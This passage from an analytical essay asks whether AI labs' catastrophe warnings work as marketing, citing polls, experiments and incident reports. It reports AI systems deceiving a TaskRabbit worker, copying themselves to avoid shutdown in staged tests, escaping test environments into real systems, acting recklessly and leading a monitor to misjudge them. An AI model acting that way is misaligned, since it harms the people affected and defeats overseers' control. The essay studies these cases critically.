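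This substantially changed two beliefs. People became more pessimistic about AI's impact on society and less confident that testing could make AI safe. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data would be if opinions had changed with how probable they would be if opinions hadn't. They treat a factor above 10 as strong evidence. The factor was about 147,000 for AI's impact on society and about 37 for safety testing.

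The table compares the warned group with the average of the four neutral groups. The first three rows are in points on a five-point scale, and the rest are in percentage points.

| Belief | Change after the warning | Average change in the neutral groups |
|---|---|---|
| AI has a positive impact on society | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| Testing can make AI safe | −0.3 | +0.2 |
| Humans could lose control of AI | −0.1 | −0.5 |
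| AI will match human doctors in 10–20 years | −4 | −3 |
| AI will match human teachers in 10–20 years | +4 | 0 |
| AI will replace human experts | +9 | +1 |

Hou and colleagues tested only the change within the warned group, and they found nothing conclusive about loss of control. But they asked different questions about it before and after the reading. Agreement fell in every group, perhaps because the later questions described more extreme possibilities, such as humans being unable to turn AI off. It fell least among people who had read the warning, so the warning probably made them more afraid of losing control of AI.

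The last three rows come closest to measuring perceived capability, and none shows a clear change. The capability claim predicts the rise in the share of people who expected AI to replace human experts, but in a group this small the rise could easily be chance. Hou and colleagues also averaged the answers to six questions about whether AI would match or replace people, including whether participants would want it to. That average didn't change at all. Participants ended up more frightened of AI, but there was little sign that they thought it more capable.

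Hoes and Gilardi used the word "capability", but their results don't fill the gap. They asked how likely it was that AI would cause, or be capable of causing, a particular harm, and later recognised that this question mixed several things together. The critics' argument also depends on people inferring general ability from dangerousness, and someone could decide that AI is more capable of ending civilization without thinking it any better at drafting a contract. In their May experiment, Hoes and Gilardi also asked about the "perceived power of AI", which is closer to what the critics mean. Their article doesn't report the answers, but the data are public.

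Warnings can persuade people that AI is dangerous. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people who came to hear Nate Soares speak at Harvard in March 2026. Among the 89 who answered both before and after the event, the average estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction, or something similarly severe and permanent, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

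The study had no control group, the audience had chosen to attend, and one of the two researchers was the speaker. The survey also had no question about whether anyone left thinking AI would be useful at work.

### Gods, brains and thieves

People's comparisons give some idea of which images of power make AI attractive. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked about 12,000 Americans between May 2023 and August 2024 what AI is like, and sorted the answers into 20 common metaphors. Tools and brains each accounted for about 10 percent, and search engines for 9 percent. About 1 percent of people compared AI to a god, and 0.5 percent to a thief.

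Cheng and colleagues found that people who described AI as a brain or a god trusted it more and were more willing to use it, even after accounting for age, gender, race and how often they already used AI. People who called it a thief trusted it less. The participants mostly had in mind a god that knows everything, not one that might destroy the world, so the link between the god metaphor and trust may support the critics less than it seems to. The researchers also scored how warm and how competent each metaphor made AI sound, and both qualities went with trust. Of the 20 metaphors, only the thief made AI sound cold on average, though it still made AI sound competent.

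None of the 20 metaphors was a weapon. A bomb is powerful but not warm, so comparing AI to one might affect trust more like the thief metaphor than the god metaphor, though this is a guess. The associations may also arise because people who already like AI choose flattering metaphors for it.

The warmth implied by the metaphors also rose 41 percent over the period, while the competence they implied fell 8 percent. If warnings from the heads of the labs were steadily making AI seem more powerful, implied competence should have risen. But people were also trying chatbots during those months and discovering the chatbots' mistakes, which may have offset any effect of the warnings.

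In an earlier American experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* found that people who read a description of AI as a Pandora's box supported it less than people who read one of it as social progress. Pictures of menacing AIs from films made no difference. The gap could come from the appeal of progress as much as from fear. Either way, a company that wanted public support would do better to talk about progress.

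### A frightened public

By the autumn of 2026, most Americans were uneasy about AI. In an AP-NORC poll published that October, 64 percent of US adults said AI was developing too fast, and 8 percent said too slowly. A Quinnipiac poll in September found that 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

Such figures can't show how much of the worry came from executives, since layoffs, cyberattacks and people's own experience of AI may also have contributed. In June 2023, days after industry leaders signed the extinction statement, the research organisation Rethink Priorities found that 59 percent of US adults agreed with it and 26 percent disagreed. Yet the statement had barely affected how much people worried, since 68 percent worried about AI only a little or not at all in daily life, compared with 71 percent in April.

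If the warnings are meant to advertise AI to the public, they don't seem to have succeeded. A company doesn't normally want most of its potential customers to think its product is arriving too quickly and might kill them. The labs' growing sales suggest that people can use a product they fear, but fear is unlikely to be why they buy it.

Critics can answer that the warnings are aimed at investors and officials, not the public. This is reasonable, and the evidence about investors doesn't rule it out. But officials depend on voters, and frightened voters make strict regulation more likely. The critics also need to say what would count as the campaign failing with investors and officials. Otherwise they could treat public enthusiasm as proof that the campaign had worked while dismissing public hostility as irrelevant.

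Two other surveys suggest how public fear could still help the companies. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) reports that across nine countries, people who saw AI as riskier were more likely to support military uses of it, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. They suggest that some people take high risk as a sign that a technology is consequential, rather than as a reason for the public sector to avoid it. Critics give a similar explanation for why the bomb comparison appeals to governments. But the survey measured a correlation, and people who feel threatened by foreign rivals may both fear AI and want their own army to have it.

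Alternatively, extinction may be a fairly safe subject for a company to raise. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people to see which would move them to act. Risks to jobs and children worked best, and existential risk worked worst in every demographic group. This supports Calo's view that the industry can tolerate public concern about extinction more easily than concern about present harms. A company that wanted to seem powerful without provoking a political movement would talk about extinction rather than jobs. Dario Amodei's warning about entry-level jobs doesn't fit that strategy.

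### Testing the bomb comparison

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that varies a nuclear comparison while keeping everything else the same. This is surprising, since Hatz describes the analogy as particularly influential in public debate, policy and research.

The most direct evidence comes from people who rejected the comparison. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* asked a new sample about the extinction statement and analysed the explanations of those who disagreed. About 36 percent of them said other problems mattered more, and many objected specifically to the mention of nuclear war. "It's not nuclear war bad," one wrote. Another concluded that extinction was a long way off because Siri couldn't reliably take their dictation.

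Rethink Priorities suggested that comparisons with other major threats might provoke a backlash, but it couldn't tell from its data whether the comparison in the statement had done so. The statement was least likely to impress people who disagreed with it, so their comments are weak evidence of how everyone else reacted.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* comes closer to the right method. It randomly assigned AI experts to read one of four passages, including a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner and a *Wired* article that didn't mention existential risk. But the passages differed in author, style and subject, so the design couldn't isolate the effect of any one comparison.

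To test the capability claim, researchers could give people different versions of a short news story about a new AI model. The versions would describe the same abilities and differ only in the chief executive's remark.

| Chief executive's remark | What it adds |
|---|---|
| The model will be available next month | Nothing, so this is the baseline |
| The model is as important as electricity | Importance without danger |
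| The model's successors could cause a global catastrophe | Danger without the bomb |
| The same warning, with a comparison to the atomic bomb | The bomb itself |

The difference in responses to the last two versions would show the effect of the bomb comparison. Comparing responses to the bomb and electricity analogies would show whether a frightening boast impresses people more than an ordinary one. The researchers could also attribute the same remarks to an academic with nothing to sell, to see whether readers discount a warning from someone who would profit from it.

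After reading the story, participants would guess how many of 20 ordinary office tasks the model could complete, and earn a small payment for accuracy. The researchers would need to run the model on those tasks beforehand, because the critics claim that warnings make AI seem more powerful *than it is*. Suppose the model can do 14 of the tasks. If readers of the baseline story guess 10 and readers of the bomb story guess 13, the comparison has made AI seem more powerful but has also made the guesses more accurate. If the guesses are 14 and 17, the comparison has led readers to overestimate the model, as the critics claim. Participants could also choose between a month's subscription and a sum of money, which would show whether being impressed makes people more willing to buy.

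With about 400 people per version, the researchers would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, which is usually considered small. They should repeat the experiment with professional investors, people who buy software for companies, and legislative staff, since critics say the warnings work on these groups. Investors could estimate what the lab is worth, and legislative staff could say whom they would consult about regulating it.

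One story can't reproduce years of warnings, and if those warnings have already convinced everyone that AI is immensely powerful, another comparison might have no effect. The researchers could partly get around this by running the same test on a fictional technology, such as a new industrial chemical whose maker compares it to the bomb. If people then expected the chemical to be better at its ordinary job, that would show that fear can help sell a product nobody had heard of before.

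## How the warnings have held up against events

Some of the labs' warnings are now old enough to check. Critics who say the warnings exaggerate AI's capabilities would expect AI to have turned out weaker than the labs suggested. Safety advocates reply that events have confirmed the warnings. Both sides can find examples, partly because a warning that was wrong about one model can prove right about a later one.

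### GPT-2 and GPT-4

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. It published a small version but withheld the full one, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", such as writing misleading news, impersonating others and mass-producing spam. Some researchers suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

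OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was a false alarm, although the company had called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment and hadn't predicted a disaster. The warning was early for language models in general, because machine-written spam and impersonation became common a few years later, with much better models.

Kherroubi Garcia (2026), in *Tech Futures*, treats the GPT-2 announcement as an example of "FUD" (fear, uncertainty and doubt). Gene Amdahl, a former IBM engineer, coined the term in the 1970s for the way IBM's salespeople made customers nervous about his company's computers. Kherroubi Garcia argues that AI companies now spread fear about their own products so that the public will trust only them to handle the danger. But IBM's tactic worked because a customer who was afraid to buy from Amdahl would probably buy from IBM. Although fear of GPT-2 brought OpenAI a lot of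 attention, it couldn't have brought customers, because the company had no commercial product yet.

The best-known story about GPT-4 is more damaging to OpenAI. The company released the model in March 2023 with a system card, a document that describes a model's training, tests and failures. According to the card, GPT-4 got past a captcha, a visual puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, by asking a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve it. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. The historian Yuval Noah Harari retold this on television and in the *New York Times* as evidence that AI could already manipulate people.

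Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, published in April 2026, compares the story with the transcripts of the test, which the nonprofit Alignment Research Center had run. The researchers told GPT-4 to hire a human and said it already had a TaskRabbit account. They gave it a credit card and the name Mary Brown, and dealt with the website for it. When GPT-4 lost track of the task, they reminded it that it couldn't solve captchas but the worker could. The system card left out these prompts and interventions.

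GPT-4 did make up the excuse that it had a vision impairment. Quanta explains that this is a statistically likely reason for needing help with a captcha, which is probably how the model arrived at it, but the lie still fooled the worker. The test therefore showed that a model could deceive someone during a task, but not that it could devise such a plan by itself. The system card also reported that, in early tests, GPT-4 had been ineffective at copying itself and acquiring resources on its own, though this finding got far less attention than the captcha.

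Quanta found a similar gap in a story Geoffrey Hinton told at the Royal Institution in London in July 2025. Hinton said that a chatbot facing replacement had copied itself to another server because it didn't want to be shut down. Transcripts from the safety lab Apollo Research show that researchers had told the chatbot to achieve its goal "at all cost" and given it a company email explaining how it might copy itself. Hinton told Quanta that he had relied on a paragraph in an Anthropic system card. He also argued that any sufficiently intelligent agent will realise that it must survive to achieve the goals people give it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, replied that intelligence doesn't work that way, since a person fetching you a coffee doesn't first try to accumulate all the world's resources.

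The essay calls such stories "marketing copy" and concludes that there is no reason to fear AI tricking or destroying people to avoid being shut down, unless people tell it to. Its criticism of the two stories is convincing, but the transcripts don't support so broad a conclusion, because they show only how much help those particular models had.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Dario Amodei co-authored OpenAI's 2019 paper on GPT-2. On 7 April 2026 his own company, Anthropic, announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available because of a "large increase in capabilities". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) called the rise in the model's benchmark scores "a striking leap".

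Anthropic was mainly worried about hacking. It said the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (security flaws unknown to a program's makers), including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave other companies a chance to prepare through a consortium called Project Glasswing.

flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a security blog post, looked for the evidence behind that number. The system card is 244 pages long but uses the word "thousands" only once, to describe transcripts that Anthropic had reviewed. Its section on cybersecurity has no count of zero-days, no breakdown by severity and no false-positive rate, meaning the share of reported flaws that turn out not to be flaws. The number came from a blog post and the Glasswing announcement. Tom's Hardware added that it rested on only 198 manual reviews and that, according to an analysis by the software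 company Red Hat, many of the bugs weren't security problems. It called the announcement "part-marketing, part-truth".

The missing error rate is a bigger problem than the small number of reviews. If Anthropic chose the 198 reports at random, they would be enough to estimate the share of genuine flaws to within about 7 percentage points. But the error rate determines how much work defenders face. If a model reports 5,000 flaws, defenders have 4,500 to repair if 90 percent are real, but only 500 if 10 percent are real, and they would first have to work through 4,500 false alarms.

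Cal Newport wrote in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* that some early independent tests made Mythos look like an existing model, Claude Opus 4.6, tuned to do better on a handful of benchmarks. He thought people should now discount almost everything the AI companies say about their own products.

The British government's AI Security Institute, which has no model to sell, tested Mythos. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found the model "a step up" from earlier ones in a field that was already improving quickly. Mythos solved 73 percent of expert-level hacking exercises, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. But the simulated network had no security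 monitoring and nobody defending it, so the test couldn't show how Mythos would do against a defended one.

A month later, a newer version of the model took over the same network in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulation, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). In November 2025 the institute had estimated that AI's hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened this to 4.7 months. The change raised the implied growth over a year from almost threefold to almost sixfold. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster rate, although the institute couldn't tell whether this was a new trend or a single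 jump.

These tests didn't check the claim about thousands of flaws, so the bloggers' complaint stands. But the results are hard to reconcile with Newport's suggestion that Mythos was an old model tuned for benchmarks. Anthropic's general claim that Mythos was much better at hacking than earlier models has independent support.

In July, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found a way to weaken HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a better attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained on his blog, Cryptography Engineering (2026), that outsiders could check the first result far more easily than the second. If an attack recovers secret keys within hours, the company can release the code for anyone to run. A small theoretical speed-up may need a computer-checked proof,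 and human experts still have to check that it proves the right statement.

Like OpenAI with GPT-2, Anthropic eventually offered the public a related model, but it added restrictions. Claude Fable 5 was a version of the later Claude Mythos 5 with safeguards against misuse. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts and passed others to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Safeguards that keep hackers from using a model's full abilities can therefore also keep outsiders from checking whether the company has exaggerated those abilities.

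OpenAI took a similar approach that September. It said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that it would soon release the model broadly but at first give only trusted testers its strongest hacking capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) noted that both companies were trying to reassure governments about risk and impress Wall Street at the same time.

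### A forecast about hacking

On 27 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies published an open letter saying that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that the companies expected many threats to hospitals, water treatment plants and other critical infrastructure. They also made the testable prediction that people would use AI for a growing number of increasingly complicated attacks in the months ahead (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

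The first half of the prediction came true within three months. On 24 November, CyberScoop reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The second half has held up less well. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

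The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models, which anyone can download, or with illicitly resold access to other models. Keeping the strongest models from the public therefore couldn't have prevented all of these attacks. Some of the letter's signatories sell security products, so they stood to gain from the advice to spend more on defence. The advice was still good if the British agency is right about how many of the attacks ordinary precautions would have stopped.

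### Models that entered real systems

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed unintended intrusions by their models. OpenAI reported on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through an unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic searched its records and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations during security tests. The Claude models were told to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. They were also told in their prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet.

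Skeptics again suspected that Anthropic was seeking publicity. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* asked whether Anthropic's disclosure was "real worry or marketing". Chirag Mehta, an analyst at the firm, summed up the company's message as a boast that it was much better than OpenAI because "We got 3."

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) said that Claude had used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, while OpenAI's models had exploited a novel flaw. It also called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. A company trying to market its product as frighteningly independent would have emphasised sophisticated techniques and a failure of alignment instead.

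In September, Anthropic withdrew much of that reassurance in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It had found a fourth incident and now judged that the models had been misaligned, both in tending to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet and in pursuing their task recklessly. Anthropic admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written.

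The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published malicious software that 15 real systems installed. Anthropic reran parts of this test, edited to make it clearer that the surroundings were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more readily but stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the scenario, it was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models.

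Anthropic had an interest in how people read these events, and its first account shows that this could lead it to understate the problem as well as exaggerate it. That makes outside evidence especially valuable. On 4 August, the AI Security Institute reported its own incident, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that in this case the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so a misconfiguration can't explain the incident. Anthropic also agreed to give the evaluator METR wide access to its records and staff for an independent investigation.

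The incidents fit only part of the usual account of extinction, in which a system secretly acquires a goal of its own. Anthropic found that each model was working alone on its assigned task, without hiding its actions or pursuing any further goal. Richard Seymour could cite this in support of his thermostat comparison. But real organisations still suffered break-ins, so a system can evidently do something its makers didn't want without having desires of its own.

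The reassurance in the Quanta essay that AI is safe unless people tell it to do harm also looks weaker after July. People had told the models to attack a company, but it was a fictional one inside a simulation. Mitchell had warned in the same essay that systems with access to the real world could have catastrophic effects even if they were only playing a role.

Safety advocates have long argued that tests may miss dangerous behaviour, and the incidents support this argument. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. When the company later tested a new monitoring system on the Mythos 5 transcript, the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. But Anthropic reported that the filters on its public model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three main incidents.

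### Mathematics and encryption

In May 2026, Emily Bender was still describing the industry's warnings as unsubstantiated claims of power. Results in mathematics have since made that position very hard to defend. On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. AI also helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the six months to early December, more than between 1992 and 2025. A computer-checked proof doesn't depend on the reputation of the company that announces it. Such proofs don't show that AI can run an office or overpower an army, but nobody can now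 dismiss the labs' claims on the ground that their models only imitate text.

Mathematical ability also has military uses. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that since the summer, at least three labs had been telling the National Security Agency (NSA) that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The labs had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause this work, partly because it feared that China could steal the results.

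VandeHei couldn't establish whether all the labs complied. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, cites two people who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused, Anthropic as early as October. The agency was also considering whether to require security clearances for such sensitive work and to demand to see significant findings first.

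The public learned about the problem in a confusing order. On 30 November, Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on quantum-resistant encryption. Independent cryptographers agreed that it wasn't practical, but the announcement still caused a backlash among security experts. Two days later, American agencies revealed that AI companies had disclosed other discoveries, which affected some systems in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA still told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to newer encryption.

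On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, but they did not affect the American government's new quantum-resistant standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had restricted access to the findings and said they would not publish their methods. They also moved their deadline for replacing their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027.

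This is weak evidence by Green's standard, because outsiders can't run an attack they can't see. But the NSA, the main American code-breaking agency, has experts who can judge such results. Its code-breaking role may have given it its own reasons to want the research stopped, but it would have little reason to restrict results it thought were worthless.

The companies' tone doesn't fit the marketing charge well either. They had what may be the most alarming discovery any AI lab has made, and they used the statement to calm people. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the statement as part of an effort coordinated with the White House after a week in which Bitcoin plunged and cybersecurity shares soared. Critics could say that a company gains more from a secret weapon that the government takes seriously than from a frightening press release. That argument would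 support the state claim, but critics who made it would also be conceding that the capability is real.

The episode may be the closest parallel to the bomb so far. In 1940, before the Manhattan Project existed, American physicists agreed to withhold papers on nuclear fission so that Germany couldn't use them. The labs are now withholding mathematics for a similar reason. The danger is very different, however, because software updates can replace the weakened encryption, and the NSA already recommends replacements, but no comparable fix exists for a city after a nuclear attack.

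### An experiment in biology

The labs have also warned that AI could help amateurs make biological weapons. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would give dangerous help to people with only basic training. The next month, researchers began a large experiment relevant to this warning.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a real laboratory, working on tasks that represented steps in making a virus. Half could use only the ordinary internet. The rest could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Opus 4, with the companies' safety filters switched off.

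Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 people without it (6.6 percent). Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The result counts against the idea that a chatbot could turn an amateur into a virologist.

The experiment doesn't rule out that AI helped, though. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 percent of people to succeed without AI and 40 percent with it. Because so few succeeded in either group, the experiment had only a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

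The results were very different when novices worked only on computers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. On three of the four tests with expert scores, they also beat experts who didn't have AI. The difference between the two studies suggests that AI was much better at supplying knowledge than at teaching people to work with their hands. The models often did better alone than with a novice's help, so some participants probably lowered the scores.

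Both studies are evidence against the simple version of the misuse warning, that an amateur needs only access to a chatbot, but also against simply dismissing the warning. Anthropic had said only that it couldn't rule out dangerous help, and the laboratory experiment couldn't rule it out either. The models used in the experiment were more than a year out of date by December 2026, and Hong and colleagues caution against using the results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

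The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, helped to pay for the laboratory experiment. It had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, but no authority over the design. This funding counts against the charge that the labs wanted the public to believe in a biological threat regardless of the evidence, because the study could weaken the case for one.

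### Grading the warnings

A single verdict on "the warnings" would hide how differently they have turned out.

| Type of warning | Best evidence for it | Best evidence against it | Grade so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability:** AI will soon be very powerful | Solved mathematical problems and the AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos | GPT-2, the missing human prompts in the GPT-4 story, and the unchecked count of Mythos's discoveries | Largely right, with exaggeration in particular cases |
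| **Misuse:** people will do great harm with AI | The rise in AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026 | Few of the attacks were beyond ordinary defences, and AI gave novices little measurable help in the laboratory | Right about more attacks, unproven about catastrophic ones |
| **Loss of control:** AI will act against its makers' wishes | Models entered real systems, and tests had not predicted it | The models kept to their assigned tasks and didn't hide | Partly right, on a small scale |
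| **Extinction:** AI will kill all or nearly all humans | None directly, though the other three could be steps toward it | No known case of an AI system pursuing such a plan | Untested |

The critics were right to doubt the captcha story and the danger of GPT-2, but they have done worse when generalizing from particular exaggerations. In October 2026 Jones listed the industry's predictions, including lost jobs and loss of control, and wrote that "None of that has come to pass." But three months earlier OpenAI's models had broken out of their test environment. In the same article, Jones also complains that nobody has offered evidence of recursive self-improvement, which is a fair complaint against anyone who predicts extinction on that basis.

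The warnings about how powerful AI would become have held up best. Critics can no longer assume that the labs are exaggerating, although they can still show that such warnings help to sell the product. Safety advocates can point to a good record of predicting AI's capabilities, but they may still be wrong about whether those capabilities will lead to disaster.

AI has so far done nothing comparable to the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, where two bombs killed more than 100,000 people. This is evidence against the claim that AI already resembles the bomb, but it is weaker evidence against warnings about the future, because in 1944 nobody had yet died in a nuclear explosion.

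Nobody, however, has a calculation for extinction by AI comparable to the one physicists had for the atomic bomb. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists working in Britain, calculated roughly how much uranium a bomb would need and how powerful it would be. Their figure for the uranium was much too low, but other physicists could find the error and correct it. Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction by AI, more than 10 percent, and Jensen Huang's, zero, are both judgements.

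Time won't settle that disagreement either. Nobody would be left to confirm Hubinger's estimate if AI killed everyone, and survival would be consistent with it, since he thought survival more likely all along. Suppose someone considers it equally likely that the true risk over the decade is 10 percent or zero. If humanity survives the decade, their confidence in the 10 percent figure should fall only from 50 percent to about 47 percent. Events can better test whether the steps that would have to come first are happening, such as whether models outside staged tests hide goals from their developers, copy themselves without permission or resist being switched off.

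Amodei warned that AI could take over the internet by about September 2027 unless companies spent more time on safeguards. If this has not happened by then, critics will count the warning as another false alarm, and Amodei may say that the safeguards worked. To tell who is right, outsiders would need to know what the models could have done without those safeguards, and the companies currently hold most of that evidence.
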